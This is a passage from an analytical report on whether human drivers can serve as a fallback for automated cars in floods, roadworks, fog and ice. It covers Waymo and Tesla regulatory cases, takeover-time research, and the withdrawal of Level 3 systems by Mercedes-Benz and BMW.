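Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended service in six cities by 25 May, and described footage of one of its cars stopped in Atlanta with water almost up to its headlights. Service resumed in Atlanta later that month. It is unclear whether Waymo has since completed the final remedy. In November, its cars got stuck again on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis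 get stuck* (2026).

Human drivers also misjudge floods, and people in the United States regularly drown after driving into them. A person at the wheel still has some advantages, such as remembering that a particular underpass floods or watching how deep the car ahead sinks. Software could learn to do both, and Waymo's changes to its maps are a start on remembering which places flood.

### Roadworks

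Cones and barriers are brightly coloured, so sensors usually detect them, but working out what they mean is harder. On an American freeway, the cones along a closed lane may stand 30 metres apart or more, which leaves room for several cars to pass between them. People understand that they shouldn't drive through the gaps, but software that searches for free space may treat the gaps as openings unless it has learned to join the cones into a line.

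A stored map can make this worse, because it may still show a lane as open after a road crew has closed it. Fresh concrete can also mislead a car, since it is flat and grey and can look like finished road to a camera or lidar. In August 2023 a driverless Cruise car entered a construction area in San Francisco and stopped in wet concrete. It had evidently classified the surface as drivable, so nothing would have triggered a call for help until it was stuck.

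In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars did not recognise the signs, but road authorities had planned the closures in advance, so a reliable list of them could have kept the cars away.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. Another rider, whose post The Next Web quoted, described a Waymo speeding up among construction trucks with police in pursuit.

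Waymo told the regulator that the cars in the Bay Area cases had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a poor decision by a car that may have detected the cones, and the second is a missed hazard. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cases each explanation applied to.

The recall that followed covered 3,871 cars. New software improved the recognition of roadworks, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to steer cars away from planned closures and allow more remote assistance if a car entered one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, about a month before the return of passenger rides that Nusca reported.

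The update did not solve the problem. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on to the shoulder. California then banned the cars from freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" because there were workers and equipment in the construction zones. Waymo then recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, and was still working on a remedy in late November.

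Eleven cases in about six weeks is a small number for a company that gives half a million rides a week. That is roughly one in every 260,000 rides, although the rate per freeway ride must be higher because many rides never use a freeway. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these eleven. But the possible harm to a road crew on foot is severe, and the errors tend to come in clusters, with five in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day in the Bay Area, and three on 9 November. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a layout, the next may too. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but one driver's mistake is little guide to what the next driver will do. Shared software can also help a fleet once engineers have a fix that works, since they can send it to every car within days.

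People directing traffic pose another problem. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light, and the car has to recognise the officer, interpret the gesture and remember it. In one case, a Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car probably failed to retain the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

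### Detecting that conditions are too hard

Every fallback except an attentive driver works only if the car detects that it is in trouble, because the car itself must ask the driver to take over, begin a safe stop or call for remote assistance.

A car can get this information from its own sensors, for example by measuring how many laser pulses come back or checking whether the lanes it detects match the map. It can also get it from other cars in the fleet, or from outside sources such as weather alerts and lists of road closures. None of these is enough by itself. The official warnings in Atlanta came too late, and in San Antonio the car's sensors detected the water but its software didn't treat it as a reason to stop.

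Waymo's June update has a related weakness. Slowing down when the car detects that it might be in roadworks is sensible in doubtful cases, but it doesn't help when the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one with high confidence.

Engineers could make the alarm more sensitive, but dangerous conditions are rare, so most alarms could then be false. Suppose one wet patch in every 1,000 is too deep to cross, and a detector catches 99% of the deep ones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest. It would give about ten false alarms and one real one for every 1,000 patches. The driver of an eyes-off private car would get about ten needless takeover requests for each necessary one, and might learn to ignore them. A driverless taxi would make about ten needless stops in the road, each of which could block traffic or need help from remote staff. A less sensitive alarm would reduce these false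 alarms, but more cars would drive into deep water.

Waymo can avoid part of this trade-off by deciding for the whole fleet before the bad weather arrives. It suspended Bay Area rides ahead of a storm forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This works for forecast storms, but it stops every car in the region, including those on streets that never flood.

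## Can a driver take over in time when conditions turn bad?

A human fallback is useful only if the person can take control before the car reaches the hazard. That is easy before a trip starts, but a moving car may reach fog or a closed lane at speed while its driver is idle or doing something else.

### The steps of a takeover

A driver who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and then steady the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes most of these steps, and *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes the last. The steps overlap, and not driving for a while can slow each of them.

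Drivers notice problems more slowly after long, dull stretches of automated driving, which make them sleepy. Researchers call this effect passive fatigue. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a light alone or no warning. People also respond later if they are holding a device or doing something that occupies their eyes, because they first have to put the device down or look up.

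A driver's understanding of the situation probably suffers most in bad weather. Someone who has been driving for ten minutes already knows that a lorry is approaching in the next lane and that the tyres slipped a little on the last bend. Someone who has been reading can look up and see the lorry, but can't see that the tyres slipped, because drivers judge grip mostly through the steering wheel and pedals.

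Drivers take longer to decide what to do when more is happening around them. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) summarise an experiment by Körber and colleagues. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added less than half a second.

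Drivers can usually take the controls quickly, unless they have pushed the seat back or have a laptop on their knees. Steadying the car is harder, especially on a slippery road, where a sharp turn of the wheel that would be harmless in summer can start a skid. Assuming the same friction values as for braking distances, a car can move one lane sideways in about 1.4 seconds on dry asphalt but needs at least 3.8 seconds on ice. At 70 mph, it travels nearly 120 metres in that time.

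### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty of taking over from automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where operators watched automatic controllers and stepped in when something went wrong. Designers considered operators unreliable and automated as much as they could, which left operators with the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate. Operators therefore had to handle the hardest moments with skills that had faded because the controllers did the routine work.

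Bainbridge noted that plant operators need time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing, and that some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who has to act at once can use only the little information at hand. She also warned that an automatic controller can mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A car that keeps correcting for small slips on a freezing road could likewise keep its driver from noticing the ice.

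Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Airlines act on this by regularly sending pilots back to the simulator to practise failures. Private car owners are not required to do any similar training.

How much practice drivers lose depends on the conditions in which the feature stops working. If it switches off whenever the road is icy, an owner in Minnesota will drive on ice all winter and stay good at it. If it handles ordinary snow and fails only in the worst squalls, the owner will get little winter practice and then have to take over in the conditions that call for the most skill. So improving the feature can make the driver a worse fallback, as Urmson argued, although the number of takeovers also falls.

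### How long do people take?

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, almost all of which used driving simulators. Each experiment measured the time from a takeover request or a visible hazard until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. According to Liang and colleagues, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

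The range is this wide partly because experimenters asked people to do different things. In one experiment with an average of 0.87 seconds, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues describe, found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds' warning and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. People tend to use some of the time they get, so a slow response doesn't prove they couldn't have been faster.

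The averages can also make drivers look quicker than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals took much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side as takeover times do, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than ten.

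One in 100 is a lot for a mass-market product. If a million cars each made one takeover request a day to drivers like these, 10,000 drivers a day would still not have responded after ten seconds. Most of these delays would do no harm if the car could keep driving safely in the meantime, but in bad conditions it may not be able to.

Drivers have responded faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These were most likely test drivers, whose job was to watch the software and catch its mistakes. The average is therefore good evidence of how fast alert professionals respond, but weak evidence for owners driving home from work.

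Reviewers have tried to turn such results into a minimum warning time. Zhang and colleagues cite two reviews. According to one, less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver. According to the other, ten seconds is adequate, depending on the driver and the circumstances. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks ten seconds may be enough to resume driving straight ahead on an empty highway. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he gives an estimate, based on judgement rather than measurement, for a driver who has to take over in the middle of a confused and dangerous scene: "Maybe 45 seconds. Maybe a minute."

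### How far does the car travel?

At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres a second. If fog cuts visibility to 100 metres, an object that comes into view is 3.2 seconds away. The table shows how far the car travels at 70 mph before its driver acts, and the highest speed from which it could stop within those 100 metres. The maximum speeds assume dry asphalt and a car that does not brake until the driver does.

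| Time before the driver acts | Distance covered at 70 mph | Highest speed from which the car can stop within 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average in the experiments) | 85 m | 51 mph |
| 7 seconds (too short for a fully distracted driver, by one review) | 219 m | 28 mph |
| 10 seconds (adequate, by another) | 313 m | 21 mph |
| 45 seconds (Koopman's estimate for a confused scene) | 1.4 km | 5 mph |

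At 70 mph in this fog, a driver with the average response time would cover 85 metres before braking and hit a stationary vehicle at about 62 mph. Even an attentive driver would need 71 metres to brake, which leaves less than a second to react. On a wet road, nobody could stop in time from that speed.

An attentive driver avoids this problem by slowing down as the fog thickens, well before there is anything to hit. This is the main advantage of a driver who is watching, and response times measured after an alarm do not capture it. A driver who has stopped watching loses it, so the car itself has to slow down while it waits for them. At 21 mph it could wait ten seconds, but on a motorway faster traffic might then come up behind it.

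The table also shows why a car cannot simply hand control to its driver when it can't interpret a scene. To give 45 seconds' notice at 70 mph, it would have to detect the problem 1.4 kilometres ahead. Koopman concludes that a person may be able to help reliably only after the car has brought itself to a stable state.

### Control after the first response

Most of these experiments measure the time until the driver first brakes or steers, but the car may be far from under control at that point. Martens and Zhang note that their meta-analysis covered how long drivers took to take over but not how well they drove afterwards.

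In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues used a simulator at the University of Leeds to study how drivers steer after automation switches off. They switched it off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Drivers who could predict the switch steered more steadily after the first ten seconds or so. The results offer some support for Koopman's estimate, but the experiment measured steering, and a car that wanders a little within its lane is not necessarily in danger.

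Liang and colleagues report that drivers given short warnings respond fast but drive poorly, partly because they overreact. Wang and colleagues also write that fast takeovers can come with abrupt braking, smaller safety margins and large sideways movements. Their own experiment produced only 33 usable takeovers from 18 people, too few to show which kind of warning works best.

Very little of this evidence concerns snow, ice or standing water directly. Zhang and colleagues describe one model of takeover times based on six simulator experiments, all of which had two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. A driver can see crashed vehicles and steer round them, but black ice may be invisible, and turning or braking hard on it may be the wrong response. Takeovers in winter are probably slower and rougher than the published averages, though it is unclear by how much.

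### Drivers who must watch and drivers who may look away

Zhang and colleagues pooled results from Level 2 and higher levels of automation, as long as participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. But on the road, an eyes-off driver has to go through every step of a takeover, while a Level 2 driver who is watching the road has already done most of the noticing, looking and understanding.

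The weakness of Level 2 is that people do not keep watching. In the trial described earlier, Google's employees had promised to pay attention, but one fell asleep at 60 mph. In 2017 Krafcik told reporters that the company had dropped features that relied on a driver to step in, because people who had lost track of their surroundings found it hard to take over.

Later research on commercial systems has found similar but less extreme results. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reviewed this research in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Several studies on real roads found that drivers using Level 2 systems spent more time on phones and in-car screens than when driving manually, and looked away from the road for longer. The agency also cited decades of research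 in other industries showing that people are bad at monitoring automation. Some let their minds wander because there is too little to do, and others deliberately misuse the system by texting or watching videos.

### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

The same investigation reconstructed two fatal crashes in which drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 feature. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand.

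On 24 February 2024 a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Ford's monitoring camera tracked the Mach-E driver's eyes. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for a total of 4.0 seconds and at the road for 1.0, in three separate glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told Ford that the screen was showing directions to a charging station.

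The driver watched the road for one second out of five, and the car covered about 167 metres in those five seconds. Ford's system still rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because each glance at the road reset the timer for its distraction alert. It had alerted him 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

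On 3 March 2024, another Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of those two cars were killed. The Mach-E driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone, but the monitoring system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash.

Investigators then put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen because it could not see the phone.

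The NTSB concluded that the drivers in both Ford Mach-E crashes had enough opportunity to see the hazard and avoid it. In each case the vehicle ahead had swerved out of the way, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. The NTSB named distraction and overreliance on the automation as causes of both crashes, along with alcohol in Philadelphia. It also criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits.

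These crashes only partly support the main objection to a human fallback. Weather played no part in either. An alert driver would very probably have avoided hitting the Honda, and a drunk driver at 72 mph in a work zone is dangerous with or without automation. The crashes are mostly evidence that a driver who is present, and whom the car counts as attentive, may still not be ready to take over. In fog or snow, the same driver would have less time to do so.

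### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The most direct evidence about poor visibility comes from NHTSA's preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD (PE24031), opened on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four cars had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars.

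On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the agency's last investigative step. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and the number of cars covered had risen to 3,203,754. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the agency's findings.

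Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a system to detect when its cameras were degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, in which the driver got no alert or too little time to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

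The car was not going to brake for the vehicle ahead, and it did not warn the driver. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that the drivers may not have known that the car was having trouble or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. It told the agency the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which implies the other six would probably have happened anyway. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

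Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, according to NHTSA. That might help in low sun, but fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the camera.

NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026 contains 24 questions, several of them about driver takeover. The agency asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how much later it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Together, these delays show how much of the available time the car uses up before the driver can start to respond. At 70 mph with 100 metres of visibility, a car that took two seconds to alert its driver would leave 1.2 seconds to respond.

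The request also refers to a 2024 change to Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert, in which Tesla turned the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Judging by the meta-analysis, drivers will probably respond more slowly to a silent alert, particularly if they aren't looking at the screen. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers a nuisance, since NHTSA also asked what the company had done to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. NHTSA asked for the reasons for the alert change and any tests behind it. It also asked for more material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

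Tesla had until 12 August to reply. By early December neither Tesla nor NHTSA appeared to have published an answer, and the agency had not announced a recall or closed the case. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the upgrade raised the possibility of a recall of all 3.2 million cars.

The nine crashes show that FSD's warnings can come too late for the driver to do anything useful, but they do not show that FSD is worse than a person in poor visibility. People driving without assistance also crash in fog and low sun. Nine crashes are very few for a feature that had covered ten billion miles by May 2026, though nobody has published how many of those miles were in fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it was examining six more recent incidents.

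### Can carmakers make the driver a better fallback?

Stricter monitoring is the most obvious improvement. Ford's system gave its first alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds straight. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates cars for safety, asks for an alert after three. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds in any 30, and only a look at the road of at least two seconds resets that count. The San Antonio driver's brief glances at the road would not have reset it, so a car that met the Euro NCAP rules would probably have warned him again before the crash.

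It is less certain that he would have responded, because he had already received two alerts in the last half-minute and gone back to the screen. Cameras also track only the eyes, so they can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Besides alerting the driver, a system could slow the car or refuse to engage again for the rest of the trip, which would give drivers a reason to keep watching.

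Earlier warnings would especially help eyes-off drivers. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. It might allow five seconds for someone who has just glanced at a message and 15 for someone deep in a film. However, they found that warnings can come too early, because extra time brings little improvement beyond a certain point and drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. A car might avoid some of this by first telling the driver to look up and later asking them to drive.

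A car can give its driver enough time to take over only if it gets information about the hazard early enough. A car that detects a patch of fog at 100 metres cannot give its driver 15 seconds, however accurately it predicts how much time the driver needs.

Carmakers could also limit the feature to suitable conditions. A car might refuse to engage it in heavy rain, near freezing or wherever its map shows roadworks, and lower its maximum speed as visibility falls. NTSB recommended that federal guidelines cover maximum speeds matched to what a system can do. Such limits would make the handover earlier and calmer and keep drivers in practice, which addresses part of Bainbridge's concern. But owners would lose the feature on many days when it would have worked well. Carmakers that sell convenience will be reluctant to accept that, and NHTSA quotes a Tesla post claiming that FSD can drive in whiteout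 conditions.

Supporters of driver assistance also reply that investigators see only the failures. Nobody files a report when a driver notices fog, takes the wheel and slows down. Suppose that FSD on its own would have crashed 1,000 times in poor visibility and that drivers prevented 991 of those crashes. The record would show nine crashes. It would also show nine if FSD would have crashed 18 times and drivers had prevented only half. Crash reports alone therefore cannot show whether the human fallback is excellent or poor.

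Drivers can also cause crashes by stepping in. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that FSD had been on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Condon. It is unclear why he did so, and the case may have had nothing to do with a takeover. But a count of the crashes drivers prevent by stepping in would have to subtract the ones they cause.

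Carmakers could judge whether drivers take over in time much better than outsiders can. Their cars record when a driver takes over, and engineers could replay each case in simulation without the driver's input to estimate whether the car would have crashed. NHTSA asked Tesla for data on crashes, alerts and mileage, and for any research on driver reaction times, but not for the number of times drivers took over successfully in fog, glare or dust.

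## What happened to cars that let the driver look away?

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have each sold cars that could drive themselves in slow motorway traffic while the driver watched a film. By the end of April 2026, both had dropped this feature, known as Level 3 automation, from their newest flagship saloons. If driver assistance is to develop step by step into driverless cars, Level 3 has to work, at least for a while, because it is the step in between. The German cars are the best test of it so far because ordinary owners used them on public motorways.

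### Cars for the traffic jam

According to Mercedes-Benz, it was the first carmaker to meet the United Nations rules for Level 3, in December 2021. Its system, Drive Pilot, could then drive at up to 60 km/h on 13,191 kilometres of German motorway. Nevada and California allowed it in 2023, with a limit of 40 mph. At the end of 2024 the German regulator let Mercedes raise the limit in Germany to 95 km/h, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported. BMW's system, Personal Pilot L3, reached the 7 Series in March 2024. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, it worked only in Germany, at up to 60 km/h, on motorways with a barrier between the two directions.

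At those speeds, both systems were mainly useful in traffic jams. The original European version of Drive Pilot needed a vehicle to follow, and Mercedes-Benz warned owners that it would not work if that vehicle was too far ahead or too wide. The car kept to its lane and could not overtake. Following another vehicle also made roadworks and floods less of a problem, because a lane that a vehicle has just driven down is probably open and passable.

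Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE POLIT Supplement* (2024), the American owner's manual for the system, describes how the car returned control. If the system had advance notice that the approved stretch was ending or a tunnel lay ahead, lights on the steering wheel turned from turquoise to yellow and the display counted down the distance. If it reached a limit without notice, the lights pulsed red and a warning tone sounded. If the driver did nothing, the tones came faster and the seatbelt tightened. After at most ten seconds the car briefly jabbed the brakes, switched on its hazard lights and braked to a stop. It then set the parking brake, unlocked the doors and, if possible, called Mercedes' emergency centre. BMW also promised a controlled stop if the driver ignored the signals, but its launch announcement gave no time limit.

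One of the reviews described earlier considered a ten-second warning adequate for a distracted driver. How much the car has to manage alone during that time depends on its speed. The braking distances below use the same friction values as before.

| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Braking distance, dry asphalt | Braking distance, packed snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (BMW, and Mercedes at first) | 167 m | 20 m | 71 m |
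| 95 km/h (Mercedes in Germany from late 2024) | 264 m | 51 m | 177 m |
| 130 km/h (what Mercedes wants next) | 361 m | 95 m | 332 m |

At 60 km/h on a dry road, the car can stop within 20 metres of noticing an obstacle, so in an emergency it can brake without the driver's help. Stopping in its lane is also fairly safe when the traffic behind is crawling. Level 3 therefore worked best where the car could act as its own fallback, and the driver's main job was to resume driving when the jam cleared or the approved road ended.

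### Hard conditions switched the system off

California DMV (2023) permitted Mercedes to operate Drive Pilot on highways in daylight, but not in construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads or any weather that impaired the system. The manual lists more restrictions. Drive Pilot might be unavailable in darkness, low temperatures or any precipitation. It might also be unavailable if it detected roadworks, an accident or a pedestrian near the lane, if the lane markings were missing, or if the car's stability control had just intervened. It needed clean sensors and enough washer fluid to keep them clean. BMW's system did work in the dark, which was its main selling point against Mercedes.

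These lists contain nearly all the hard conditions that the case for a human fallback relies on. Both companies handled snow and roadworks by not letting the car drive itself there, rather than by having a driver take over, so in a snowstorm the owner of a Level 3 Mercedes drove it like any other car.

Drivers may still have to take over while the car is moving, because rain can start halfway through a jam and dusk can fall during an afternoon commute. The car had to notice such changes, which is partly why it carried a moisture sensor and received hazard warnings through its navigation system. But taking over at 60 km/h as drizzle begins is easy compared with taking over at 110 km/h as a snow squall closes in. The German systems are fair evidence that people can manage the drizzle, but hardly any evidence about the squall, because their makers kept the cars out of such conditions.

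Mercedes did not rely entirely on the takeover request either. It told drivers to take control without being asked if they noticed an evident fault, which assumes that someone allowed to watch a film is still somewhat aware of the car. It also required drivers to remain able to respond. The cabin camera had to see both eyes, very dark sunglasses could disable the system, and the seat had to stay close enough to the wheel and pedals.

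Data from customers' cars could have shown how quickly owners looking at a screen respond on a real motorway, which simulators cannot show. The American version recorded the time of every takeover request and every change of control. But Mercedes stated in the manual that it does not receive these records, which stay in the car, where a workshop can read them out for the owner. Unless Mercedes collected the same information some other way, it learned little from several years of real takeovers about how often drivers responded late.

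### Why Mercedes and BMW stopped

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class that it presented in January 2026. Its spokesperson Tobias Mueller told The Verge that the system did not offer customers much benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. The Verge's report, which techyes' *Mercedes drive pilot level 3 scrapped* reproduces, also cites middling demand and high production costs. In February, a BMW spokesperson said the company was dropping Personal Pilot from the 7 Series facelift in April because of limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global, which also reports that Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 before the system went on sale.

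The price helps explain the weak demand. BMW charged 6,000 euros. In Germany, Mercedes charged between 5,000 and 9,000 euros, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). In the United States, it charged $2,500 a year, and ABI Research calculated that a customer there would have to subscribe for about two and a half years before Mercedes earned as much as BMW did from one sale.

For that money, the owner got a feature that seldom worked. Suppose an American subscriber sat in slow freeway traffic for 20 minutes on each of 220 working days, or about 73 hours a year, and that darkness, cold, rain and roadworks made the feature unavailable for half that time. The subscription would then have cost about $68 for every hour the driver could look away. These figures are invented. A German commuter in December would have been able to use the feature even less, because the sun in Stuttgart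 rises after eight and sets at about half past four.

The hardware was expensive too. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* singles out the cost of lidar, which Mercedes-Benz regarded as essential for Level 3 and above. Drive Pilot used more than 35 sensors, as well as a map and positioning system accurate to a few centimetres.

Outside analysts gave two further reasons. S&P Global points to liability, because the manufacturer is responsible while a Level 3 system is driving. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's explanation was incomplete and that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the design of the cars supports it. Both makers limited their systems to low speeds, good weather and simple roads, which make it easier for a person to take over and less serious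 if they do not.

Customers would not pay 6,000 euros for a system they could use only in a dry traffic jam, and the makers could not easily widen its use without a better way to handle sudden hazards at speed. The law was not the only obstacle in Germany. S&P Global reports that Germany is one of the few countries to have adopted the UN rules that now allow Level 3 at up to 130 km/h with automatic lane changes, yet Mercedes stopped at 95 km/h.

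The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether people want to look away from the road, since nobody has sold them a system that lets them do so on most of a journey. It is not evidence that drivers failed to take over either, because neither company gave that as a reason. But it counts against the expectation that Level 3 would earn enough to cover its costs while it improved. Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's top speed by 35 km/h between 2021 and 2024, then took it off the market a little over a year later.

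### What replaced it

Both companies went back to Level 2, with systems that do more but require the driver to keep watching. BMW's Motorway Assistant works at up to 130 km/h with the driver's hands off the wheel and changes lanes when the driver glances at the mirror. In the iX3 it comes in a package with a city feature for 1,450 euros, less than a quarter of the price of Personal Pilot, and electrive expected a similar price in the 7 Series. BMW can also sell the system in a much larger market of 60 countries because it is approved under the UN rules for driver assistance. BMW plans to extend assistance on city and country roads in Germany from 2027, according to Chilton (2026), in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*.

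BMW let its cars drive themselves at up to 130 km/h if the driver watched the road, but only up to 60 km/h if the driver could look away. The higher speed was easier to offer because the driver was the fallback and carried the responsibility.

Mercedes now sells MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. The system can drive a whole trip under the driver's supervision, including through junctions and traffic lights. It launched first in China, then in North America. In October 2026, La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that it would reach Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year, with orders opening in the first half of 2027. 快科技 lists up to 27 sensors on the new S-Class: ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. If Mercedes still considers lidar essential for Level 3, software updates alone will not turn these cars into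 eyes-off cars. That would be a problem for the idea that each release can widen the operating domain until the driver is unnecessary.

Mercedes managers have given different accounts of the company's next step. In June, Georges Massing told Dickmann (2026) that the company was "not giving up on Level 3" and was designing a version for speeds of up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather. In November the chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that Mercedes planned to skip Level 3 and go directly to Level 4, with production starting after 2030, according to 快科技. IT之家's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶太超前，当下专心搞L2未来直接上L4* (2026) traces his remarks to an interview with the American magazine Road & Track. Burzer is the more senior manager and spoke later, so Mercedes seems more likely to skip Level 3, but it may not have decided.

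Burzer's plan would still lead to a private car, but Mercedes would develop robotaxis first. The company is testing driverless S-Class prototypes in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese software company Momenta, and Massing said that experience with robotaxis would help it move towards its main goal, a privately owned Level 4 Mercedes. General Motors instead expects to apply what it learns from owners' cars to taxis.

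BMW has also left open a return to Level 3. In late November, Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the company cited weak demand but was still developing the technology.

### General Motors wants to do it at motorway speed

GM is skipping the traffic-jam stage to try to succeed where the German makers struggled. According to GM (2025), its eyes-off system, due in 2028, will combine lidar, radar and cameras, and draw on Cruise software trained on five million driverless miles. Turquoise lights on the dashboard and mirrors will show that the driver may read or answer messages.

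GM has told the public much less about how the car will get the driver back. In its announcement, it didn't give the length of the takeover warning, list the weather limits or describe what the car will do if nobody responds. It has been timing simulator volunteers as they break off from a phone game. At 70 mph a car travels nearly twice as far during a ten-second warning as a BMW did at 60 km/h, and stopping in its lane is far more dangerous when the traffic behind is moving at full speed. GM will need either sensors that detect trouble much further ahead or a car that can pull off the road by itself. A car that could always pull off the road by itself would be close to Level 4.

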